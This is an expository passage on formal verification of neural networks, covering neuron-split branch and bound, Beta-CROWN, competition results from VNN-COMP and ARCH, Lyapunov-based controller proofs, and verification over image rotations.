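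## Cutting on neurons when there are too many inputs

When every pixel of a trained image classifier's input can vary, a search over input cells can cut only a small fraction of the pixels before there are too many cells to bound. Most verifiers instead use neuron splits, each of which divides the problem into two subproblems at an unstable ReLU neuron. In one, the verifier assumes the number z entering the neuron is at least 0, so the neuron is on and outputs z. In the other, it assumes z is at most 0, so the neuron is off and outputs 0. Every input in the region meets at least one of these assumptions, so if both subproblems are safe, the region is safe. The rest of the search works as before, with subproblems in place of cells.

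### Adding the assumption to the bound

Assuming that a neuron is active or inactive replaces its output with z or 0 and also excludes part of the input region. If the bound is computed without this restriction on the inputs, it can be as loose as before the split.

For example, suppose we want to prove that max(x, y) is never more than 0.1 below the average of x and y. The margin is max(x, y) − (x + y)/2 + 0.1, and its true minimum is 0.1, where x = y. With CROWN's choice of slope, the linear bound on the unit square is −0.4. If we assume that the second neuron is off, the network outputs x and the margin becomes (x − y)/2 + 0.1. Its minimum over the square is still −0.4, at x = 0 and y = 1, but the neuron is on at that point, which therefore belongs to the other subproblem. Where the neuron is off, x is at least y, so the margin is at least 0.1.

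A slope of 1/2 would have proved this property without a split. But in a subproblem where every neuron is fixed, no slopes are left to adjust, and only the assumptions can tighten the bound.

A linear programming solver can take the assumption as one more constraint, and older verifiers used such solvers for this reason. The faster backward method could not include the constraint, because its last step minimizes a linear function over a box by picking a corner. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β that is zero or positive and controls how strongly the constraint affects the bound. The verifier adds βz to the margin if the neuron is off and subtracts βz if it is on. In both cases the extra term is zero or negative for every input that meets the assumption, so the new expression never exceeds the margin there. Its minimum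 over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the subproblem.

In the example, z is y − x, and the off case becomes

(x − y)/2 + 0.1 + β(y − x) = (1/2 − β)(x − y) + 0.1.

The minimum over the square is 0.1 − |1/2 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −0.4, and with β = 1/2 it is 0.1, the exact answer. Any β between 0.4 and 0.6 proves the property. With β = 1 the bound is −0.4 again, which is loose but still valid.

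When the backward pass reaches a split neuron, it adds β to the coefficient of z or subtracts it. This takes about as much computation as a pass without splits. The verifier improves the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, and can stop at any time with a valid bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, even after splits, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with the same inner limits, and that optimizing those limits can give a tighter one.

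With the multipliers, the verifier can also detect contradictory assumptions. Suppose one neuron receives y − x, another receives x − y − 0.1, and the verifier assumes both are on. No input meets both assumptions. If both multipliers equal t, the extra terms add up to −t(y − x) − t(x − y − 0.1) = 0.1t. This grows without limit as t rises, so a large enough t makes the bound positive, and the verifier prunes the empty subproblem. Without the multipliers, a verifier based on backward bounds could keep splitting this subproblem and would need a separate check to be complete.

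Wang and colleagues report that the resulting search was up to 1,000 times faster than searches based on linear programming. α,β-CROWN uses the bounds from this search, and the β in its name refers to them.

### How the two searches grow

Halving each of d inputs once produces 2^d cells. Splitting on N unstable neurons produces at most 2^N subproblems, however many inputs there are. For an image of 784 pixels and a network with 30 unstable neurons, halving the inputs produces about 10^236 cells, while splitting on the neurons produces at most about a billion subproblems.

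Larger networks can have thousands of unstable neurons, which makes the worst case as intractable as it is for pixels. The larger of two digit classifiers that Bunel and colleagues tested has 4,804 neurons. If all were unstable, there would be up to 2^4804 (about 10^1446) combinations. Neuron splitting is practical only when a few well-chosen splits make the bounds tight enough. On the easiest image problems described earlier, Xu and colleagues' verifier examined 2,589 subproblems on average, fewer than the 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons.

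Input cuts have advantages too. Bunel and colleagues point out that a smaller input cell narrows the range of every neuron, whereas a neuron split may not narrow the ranges in earlier layers. Input cuts also never produce empty subproblems.

The number of unstable neurons depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. Two neurons can compute the same output as

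2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both are unstable. A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify in this spirit, by making stable neurons unstable without changing the network's output. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the benchmark's problems and the next best tool solved 35.0%.

### Inputs against neurons in the same framework

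Early verifiers differed in their bounds, splits and software, which made it hard to tell why one was faster than another. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues showed that several of them were versions of branch and bound, then varied its parts separately.

With few inputs, cutting inputs worked best. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, the best method tried each of the five inputs in turn, computed a quick bound for both halves, and cut the input whose worse half had the highest bound. It solved 98.40% of the properties within one hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours. It matched Reluplex's share in about a hundredth of the time, though Reluplex's linear programming solver may have been slower. Cutting the longest edge instead required about ten times as many cells on a sample of 20 properties. A version that cut on neurons in a fixed order did about as well as the longest-edge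 rule, so choosing which input or neuron to cut mattered more here than whether to cut inputs or neurons.

Bunel and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 1,226 or 4,804 neurons. They selected problems that a general mixed-integer solver could finish within 100 seconds. The input-cutting method that had done best on ACAS Xu solved only some of them. One reason is that, to choose each cut, its rule has to bound two halves for every input, or 1,568 in total.

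Splitting on neurons was not enough by itself either, since Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and the fixed-order version all do this and solved none of these problems within 100 seconds. The fixed-order version also solved linear programs to find the lower and upper limits of every neuron. On the smaller network, each linear program took about 0.17 seconds, so finding both limits for all 1,226 neurons could take up to seven minutes per subproblem.

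The method that succeeded, BaBSR, uses looser limits that are quick to compute and a score for choosing the neuron. The main part of the score estimates how much the neuron's upper line lowers the bound. It is

(u × |l|)/(u + |l|) × size of the neuron's coefficient,

where l and u are the limits on the neuron's input. The first factor is the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU. The term counts only if the neuron's coefficient in the margin is negative, because otherwise the bound uses the lower line. A second part of the score accounts for the neuron's bias. One backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons.

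In the max(x, y) network with the property "below 1.2", the second neuron has limits of −1 and 1, a coefficient of −1 and no bias, so its score is 0.5. Splitting it raises the bound from −0.3 to 0.2, an increase equal to the score. In deeper networks the score is only an estimate of the increase, because a split also changes the coefficients and limits of other neurons.

On the full set of 1,000 problems for the larger digit network, BaBSR did clearly better than the mixed-integer solver. On the smaller network, BaBSR did better on easy problems, but the solver did slightly better on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suggest that the score becomes less reliable after many splits. BaBSR could make at least ten times as many splits on the smaller network within the time limit, so it reached that stage more often.

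Cutting inputs can be the worse choice even when there are few of them. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 artificial problems with 5, 10 or 25 inputs. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network and subtracts one copy's output from the other's. The outputs always cancel, leaving a fixed positive margin, but a bound that treats the copies' neurons separately may not reflect this. Input cutting did worst on these problems and the mixed-integer solver did best. BaBSR also did poorly, because its score assumes that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged, while here it also affects the matching neuron in the other copy.

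### Choosing better splits and reusing what they prove

Later methods addressed the weaknesses of the score. Filtered Smart Branching, which Wang and colleagues tested along with BaBSR, takes a few neurons with high scores, bounds the subproblems that splitting each one would create, and keeps the split that improves the bound most. Other researchers trained a second neural network to choose the split. A poor split can lengthen the search but cannot make a proof false, because the proof depends only on the bounds.

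The score also uses the gap at an input of 0, but the gap is smaller at other inputs, as in the earlier example from Li, Song and Li's 2026 paper on counterexample-guided branching. If the bound reaches its minimum at one of those inputs, the score overestimates how much the neuron lowers the bound.

Another improvement reuses the proof of one subproblem elsewhere in the search. Suppose a verifier prunes the subproblem in which neurons A and C are on and B is off, and then finds that the proof only needed the assumptions about A and C. No counterexample can then have both A and C on, so in any other subproblem where A is on, the verifier can fix C as off without examining the other case. This technique is known as conflict-driven clause learning in programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT. Reluplex and Planet already used a form of it, and the verifier NeuralSAT is built around it.

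The same fact can also tighten the bounds directly. If a and c are 1 when their neurons are on and 0 when they are off, "not both on" becomes the inequality a + c ≤ 1, which is called a cutting plane. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two components of α,β-CROWN, use cutting planes to tighten its linear bounds. Like the multi-neuron constraints discussed earlier, these inequalities connect neurons that ordinary linear bounds treat separately.

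For sigmoids and other smooth functions, which have no on and off states, a verifier can cut the range of values entering the function, for example into a negative and a positive part, and draw tighter lines around each part. α,β-CROWN does this with GenBaB, which also covers products and trigonometric functions. A curved function is still curved on each part, so unlike ReLU splits, these cuts do not end in exactly linear subproblems.

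### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unfinished problem earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so a benchmark of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080.

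The next table combines the rankings in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* with those that Ladner and colleagues published for 2026. The solved problems are from the 2025 main track, scored with no tolerance.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Solved in 2025, of 2,699 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 | 4 |
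| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,872 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,101 | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 1,439 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 2 |

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems in 2025, but 1,080 of them came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers. Without that benchmark, its share was 92%. The SobolBox figure needs more caution, because the tool estimates the range of outputs from samples and its "safe" answers are not proofs. It declared 795 of the text problems safe, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080.

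The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The top eight tools all used graphics processors. SuperSimple came ninth without one. It is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, computes linear bounds with fixed and then optimized slopes, and never splits. Ladner and colleagues explain that it shows which benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish advanced verifiers from one another. Agate, which came last, combined an attack with interval bounds and input cuts, the simplest search described earlier. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so its result is weak evidence of how well that search works.

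The leading tools cut inputs or neurons depending on the problem. PyRAT cuts inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA can cut both at once. α,β-CROWN cut inputs in the trimming experiments described earlier, which used the competition's benchmarks for neural controllers, ACAS Xu and computer systems.

The number of varying inputs is often a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters (weights and biases). The table below shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 benchmarks.

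| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators for driving scenes | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
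| VGG-16 photographs | 1 to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The photograph and transformer benchmarks are harder than a random sample because their designers removed the images that a basic linear bound could verify.

NNV appeared to do much better on CIFAR-100, where it declared 190 of the 200 problems safe. But α,β-CROWN was credited with counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two tools gave conflicting answers on at least 19 problems. The organizers recorded no errors for NNV under exact scoring, but 19 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

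Networks trained to be verifiable are also hard to verify. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. It failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing. At a half-width of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 66.0% of images robust for one network and 60.3% for a wider version. It ran out of time on 6.6% and 14.3%, respectively. The wider network could be robust on as many as 74.6% of the images and the narrower one on at most 72.6%, so it is unclear which is more robust.

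### The distance to language models

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about 1 trillion, about 7,200 times as many as VGG-16.

The gap is even wider for problems in which every input varies. Language models are transformers, which multiply computed values by one another and are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. The designers of the competition's vision transformers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another. These models have at most 76,000 parameters, so GPT-3 is more than 2 million times as large. Even though each pixel could change by only 1/255, the best tool left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved.

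Verifiers have improved quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or did not finish, and the competition now allows less than two minutes for each. Even with faster bounds, we would still have to decide what to prove about a language model. A box suits sensor readings and pixel values because nearby numbers usually describe nearly the same situation. Text consists of separate words, and adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while two completely different sentences can mean the same thing.

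The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, tries to avoid this problem by working with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent sentences. Its designers took requests for medical advice and questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, then made variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the variants' embeddings. The property to verify is that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters puts every point of the box in the same class.

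α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems in 2025, proving 433 boxes safe and finding counterexamples in 647. It is harder to say what the answers mean for text. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, so most corners are not close to any of the few sentences used to draw it. In the other direction, a new way of asking the same question may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

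The designers of safeNLP nevertheless argue that formal verification has a place in language systems. They point to European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and say that developers should give firm guarantees of this, formal ones if possible. They propose using small verified classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger model, which avoids having to verify the larger model.

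Bunel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that verification methods were still far from scaling to realistic networks, and Kaulen argues that better certified training has little practical value if proving the guarantees takes too much computing. A filter is small enough to verify, but its proof starts from the embedding. The language model that computes the embedding remains unverified, so it may place some rewordings of a question outside the boxes that the verifier has proved safe.

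## What has been verified when the inputs are few

Most networks with few enough inputs for a search over input cells are controllers, which take measurements such as distances, angles and speeds. A box of these inputs describes a range of physical situations, so a proof over the box is easy to interpret.

### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu prototype, which has five inputs. Four apply to most or all of the 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. For example, when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. When the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone, the network must not advise holding course.

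In 2018, Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal on these ten properties and five of their own. ReluVal finished all 15, including four on which Reluplex ran out of time. The table shows the total times for six of the original properties.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: score below a limit | 45 | over 123 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" not the worst score | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours |
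| Head-on encounter | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Intruder ahead, flying away | 42 | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | 61 hours | 47 seconds |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turns | 1 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours |

ReluVal took about 49 hours on all ten original properties together, while Reluplex took more than 13 days. ReluVal was faster partly because it bounds many cells in parallel, which Reluplex does not do. The speedup varies greatly between properties. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which compares several verifiers, likewise reports that ReluVal was fast on the first property in the table and could be very slow on the second. Wang and colleagues left two safe networks out of the second comparison because rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples for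 them.

Wang and colleagues also used ReluVal to map where a network gives the wrong advice. In one test, they fixed four inputs, let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet, and required the advice "strong right". ReluVal proved 163,915 cells safe and found counterexamples in 98,229. All the unsafe cells lay beyond 6,402 feet, so the network gives the required advice at every shorter distance in the range.

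On 40 ACAS Xu problems that have counterexamples, ReluVal found a counterexample for each. A well-known gradient attack found counterexamples for 6 of the problems when it started from 10 random inputs and for 24 when it started from 50.

Later verifiers are much faster than ReluVal. Neurify was 20 times as fast on average. In the trimming experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN took about one second on average to prove a property for one network. ReluVal had averaged 17 minutes, though on older hardware and a slightly different set of problems.

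### Proving that a controller reaches its target

Some controllers have to bring a machine to a target state and keep it there, for example to keep a drone hovering at a fixed point. A proof about single outputs does not show where a long series of them leads, so engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state of the machine (its position, tilt, speed and so on). V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every time step, it shrinks towards 0 and the machine approaches the target.

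This condition concerns one step at a time, so a verifier can check it without following the machine's path. It only has to show that V decreases after one step from every state in a region the machine cannot leave.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point in the plane moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step. Let V = x² + y². Each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9, so it multiplies V by 0.81. If V must fall by at least 10% at each step, the margin is 0.9V − 0.81V = 0.09V, which is positive everywhere except at the origin.

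For a real controller, the next state comes from the controller network followed by the machine's equations of motion. The verifier treats the whole calculation as one function of the current state s, and V may itself be a network. Yang and colleagues search a box of states but require V to fall only where it is below a threshold ρ. Each state in the box must therefore have V of at least ρ, or else V must fall enough and the next state must still be in the box. This is an "or" that contains an "and", so the margin combines a maximum and a minimum:

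margin = max(V(s) − ρ, min((1 − κ)V(s) − V(s′), room)).

Here s′ is the next state, κ is the fraction by which V must fall, and "room" is the distance from s′ to the nearest side of the box, counted as negative if s′ is outside. If the margin is never negative, every machine that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and approaches the target. These starting states form a verified region of attraction.

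Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then kept only the largest region of the form V < ρ that fit inside it. In the example with the moving point and a square box, that region is a circle covering 79% of the square. With the new condition, the region covers the whole square. For a simulated drone, the old condition failed completely because attacks kept finding counterexamples during training.

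At the target, V is 0 both before and after the step, so the smallest margin is zero and the search may never end. Yang and colleagues adjusted α,β-CROWN to favour cuts through the target, where the bounds have to be tightest. Li and colleagues instead allow a small tolerance. In their tutorial's example, V after a step must be below 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.000001. This guarantees that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, but not that it converges to 0.

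### Cutting cells during training

Yang and colleagues train the controller and V together. During training, they use an attack to search for states that violate the condition, and adjust both functions to remove the violations. They run α,β-CROWN only after training, with several values of ρ, to find the largest region where it can prove the condition.

The networks are tiny, and the drone's controller, for example, has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. In the hardest problem, the drone moves in a vertical plane and measures its surroundings only with a lidar, a laser distance sensor. A second small network estimates the drone's state from the lidar readings, so the search covers four true coordinates and four estimation errors.

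*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the cell search part of training. The method has four steps.

1. Divide the box of states into tens of thousands of cells.
2. Compute a linear bound on the worst violation in each cell, and adjust the controller and V to reduce it.
3. After each pass through the cells, halve those that are still unproved, and repeat step 2. For each cell, choose the cut that gives the lowest total training loss in the two halves.
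4. When training ends, pass the cells to α,β-CROWN, which keeps cutting the unproved ones.

The training also rewards a large region of attraction. Without this reward, training could satisfy the condition by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states in the verified region.

| System | Search coordinates | Proof time, Yang and colleagues | Proof time, Shi and colleagues | Cells after training | Cells visited in the proof | Growth in verified region |
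|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 68,686 | 12 | 2.1 times |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 596,100 | 60,079 | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 3.4 million | 134,187 | 2.0 times |
| Drone | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 29 million | 154 million | 17 times |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 20 million | 2.7 billion | 164 times |

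For the drone with lidar, 6% of the cells were still unproved after training. α,β-CROWN settled them at nearly a million cells per second. When it started from the whole box instead of the training cells, it had not finished after 12 hours.

The comparison is less one-sided when it includes training time. Shi and colleagues needed 2.8 hours in total for the drone with lidar, compared with 9 hours for the earlier method, but 1.5 hours for the drone without lidar, compared with 1.2. The verified region has 164 times the volume of the earlier one, but in eight dimensions that means only about 1.9 times the width in each direction, and it still covers only about 0.1% of the box's volume.

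Eight coordinates are already close to the limit. The 2.7 billion cells are about as many as a grid would have with 15 cells along each coordinate. With 12 coordinates, an equally fine grid would have about 130 trillion cells and take more than four years at the same rate. Shi and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its restriction to low dimensions, and they suggest also splitting on neurons during training.

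### Following a machine through many steps

Reachability analysis can prove the property without a Lyapunov function V. For each time step, it computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in. The property holds if these sets avoid all unsafe states and one of them lies entirely inside the goal.

The simplest method draws a new box around the possible states after every step. This discards the relationships between coordinates and between steps, so the dependency problem returns and the boxes can grow quickly. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this loss with a program called CLIPPER, which joins the copies of the controller and the equations of motion for all the steps into one calculation and computes linear bounds through it. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can cut the starting box, the box of states at a later step, or the range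 of a neuron. On two test problems with 96 pieces each, allowing cuts at later steps shrank the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with cutting only the starting box.

CLIPPER and five other tools ran on 12 problems from the ARCH competition, with the continuous motion converted into fixed time steps. Four of the properties were false in this version. The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, the strongest of the other tools, on the remaining eight.

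| Problem | State coordinates | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not proved |
| Steering a car | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Drone | 12 | 50 | not proved | not proved |
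| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved |

None of the six tools solved the last two problems. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA did better on steering and navigation because a box fits poorly around a set of states that rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA uses shapes that can tilt with the set.

CLIPPER never split on a neuron in these tests, because most of the looseness came from the equations of motion. The car's controller has 500 hidden neurons, but only 7 were unstable in the first pass.

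Akinwande and colleagues also tried to verify a braking system that uses a camera. A generator network turns the distance to an obstacle and four small random numbers into an image, and the controller uses the image to decide how hard to brake. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of them needed no analysis of the network, because drag alone is certain to stop the car in time from those states. Bounding the network settled the other 11. The experiments took 120 hours on a graphics processor.

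### The ARCH competition

The ARCH competition compares tools on controllers connected to simulated machines, whereas VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools run on the same hardware. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the tools' developers helped write the report and chose the settings for each problem.

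The next table shows results for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, solves a slightly different problem because it assumes the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

| Problem | State coordinates | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
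| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Drone | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller region | not proved | no result listed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result listed | not proved |

CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, cuts the starting box into a grid. It used 640 cells for the ordinary navigation controller but only 25 for the robustly trained one, so robust training can avoid many cuts here too. It used 1,024 cells for the drone. Only six of the drone's 12 coordinates vary at the start, so the problem is smaller than the number of coordinates suggests. CORA, which can describe a set of states with curved shapes, proved the same property in about a hundredth of the time.

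These systems are still small, with no controller exceeding about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. They attribute the difficulty of docking to its safety rule, which limits speed according to the distance from the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove that the rule held only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

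### What these proofs leave open

A proof about a controller relies on a mathematical model of the machine, and the choice of model can change whether a property holds. In ARCH's single-pendulum problem, the pendulum can start at up to 1.175 radians from upright and must be within 1 radian after half a second. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. The same controller violates the property if the torque updates continuously, as in immrax's model. It also violates the property in Akinwande and colleagues' version, which approximates the motion by adding 0.05 times the current rate of change to the state at each step.

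Sometimes the model of the system's dynamics is itself a neural network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) fitted a network to simulated pendulum motion and verified the Lyapunov condition using that network. It then simulated the controller with the original equations, but the proof applies only to the fitted network.

These proofs also depend on assumptions about sensors. In the lidar proof, Yang and colleagues assume that the readings are exact and that only the starting state and its estimate are uncertain, so the proof does not cover a sensor that fails in flight. It also does not cover an initial error of more than 18 degrees in the estimated tilt, which is the most the box allows. For the braking system, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include rain or glare on the camera.

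One ARCH problem includes a pilot in the system being verified. It concerns VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells the pilot when to climb or descend. The original property covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the advice, but the tools checked only fixed rules for choosing it. CORA and CROWN-Reach prove two of the four starting descent rates safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but only one if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

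A verifier also checks only the requirements it is given. A Lyapunov proof shows that a drone will approach its target, but it does not show that the drone will avoid obstacles on the way unless someone adds that requirement.

Even a written requirement may be coded incorrectly. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in the code of an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which concerned an aircraft with six state coordinates. The code should have skipped only states where all six coordinates were within 0.1 of the target. Instead, it skipped every state where at least one coordinate was that close. If each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, this leaves about 47% of the region unchecked. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not successfully train a controller for that aircraft with the corrected version.

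## Rotated and shifted images: searching over poses again

The input to an image classifier can also depend on only a few numbers, even when the picture has thousands of pixels. Suppose we want to prove that a network recognizes a picture of a 3 at every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. Rotation changes nearly every pixel, but the angle alone determines their values. Shifts add two more numbers, and scale and brightness add one each. The search can therefore use cells of poses, as the matching programs did, instead of cells of pixel values. A counterexample is a pose at which the network misclassifies the picture.

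The search handles each cell as follows:

1. Take a cell of poses, for example all angles between 4 and 5 degrees.
2. For every pixel of the transformed picture, bound its brightness over all the poses in the cell.
3. Pass these pixel bounds through the network with one of the methods described earlier, which gives a cell bound on the margin.
4. Prune the cell if the bound is positive. Otherwise, cut the range of poses and repeat.

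Many programs for this problem simplify step 4 by dividing the whole range into equal cells at the start. Step 2 is new, and most of the research is about it.

### How a pixel depends on the pose

To find the brightness of a pixel in the rotated picture, a program turns the pixel's position back by the same angle and looks up the original picture there. That position usually lies between pixels, so programs commonly use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the position is a fraction s of the way across and a fraction t of the way up the square between them, the brightness is

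(1 − s)(1 − t)p₁ + s(1 − t)p₂ + (1 − s)t·p₃ + s·t·p₄,

where p₁ and p₂ are the lower two pixels and p₃ and p₄ the upper two. As the angle changes, s and t follow sines and cosines, and the four pixels change whenever the position enters a new square. The brightness is therefore a continuous curve with bends and kinks.

The movement formula from matching gives a rough bound on this curve. In a picture 28 pixels wide, rotating by half a degree moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by 2 × 14 × sin(0.25°), or about 0.12 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an interpolated value can change by at most √2 per pixel of movement, or about 0.17 here. A cell 1 degree wide extends half a degree either side of its centre, so it can let a pixel vary by more than the 0.1 in either direction used in the digit experiments described earlier.

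### Why a box around every pixel is loose

The simplest version of step 2 gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit. The resulting box contains many pictures that no pose produces. For example, suppose a row of pixels is black except for one white pixel. Shifting the row right by t, where t is between 0 and 1, changes the white pixel's brightness to 1 − t and its right-hand neighbour's to t, so the two always add up to 1. In the box, each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the box includes an entirely black row.

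If the margin is the sum of the two pixels minus 0.5, its true value is always 0.5, but the box gives a lower bound of −0.5. Dividing the shifts into n equal cells raises the bound to 0.5 − 1/n, so the proof needs three cells. If the pixel bounds keep t as a variable, the sum is (1 − t) + t = 1, and one cell is enough.

Rotation causes the same problem. Suppose the white pixel is one step to the right of the picture's centre, and the picture turns by up to 45 degrees towards the pixel just above. The first pixel's value falls from 1 to 0.21 and the second's rises from 0 to 0.59, but their sum never drops below 0.79. The box includes a picture with values 0.21 and 0, which none of these rotations produces.

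Better pixel bounds cannot remove every impossible picture. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that if a verifier covers a set of pictures with a single set of linear bounds, its proof also covers every average of those pictures. Averaging a minus sign with a copy rotated by 90 degrees gives a faint plus sign, which a good classifier should label differently. The verifier may therefore need to split a wide range of angles into smaller ranges, however accurate the pixel bounds are.

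### Testing every distinct picture

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids bounds. Its program, VeriVis, rounds each rotated position to the nearest whole pixel instead of interpolating. As the angle grows, a pixel's position moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. The picture stays the same between consecutive crossings, so a finite list of angles produces every possible picture.

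For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, the list has at most 8,370 angles for a picture 100 pixels wide, 95,496 for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299 pixels. The number of angles grows roughly with the cube of the width, because a wider picture has more pixels and its outer pixels travel farther. Testing one picture on VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, took about 12 minutes. VeriVis only has to run the network, so it works on networks far too large for any of the bounding methods.

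Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average for one network under four simple changes, such as reflection, each with at most four versions. This average excludes rotation, for which they counted violations on ten test images per network. VGG-16 failed at an average of 8,783 angles per image.

Combining 400 whole-pixel shifts with each of the 95,496 angles gives 38 million pictures to test. At the 5.9 milliseconds per picture that VeriVis achieved on VGG-19, this would take 2.6 days for one original image. The proof also holds only for pictures made by rounding positions. With interpolation, brightness changes continuously with the angle, so there are infinitely many distinct pictures.

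### Linear bounds on each pixel

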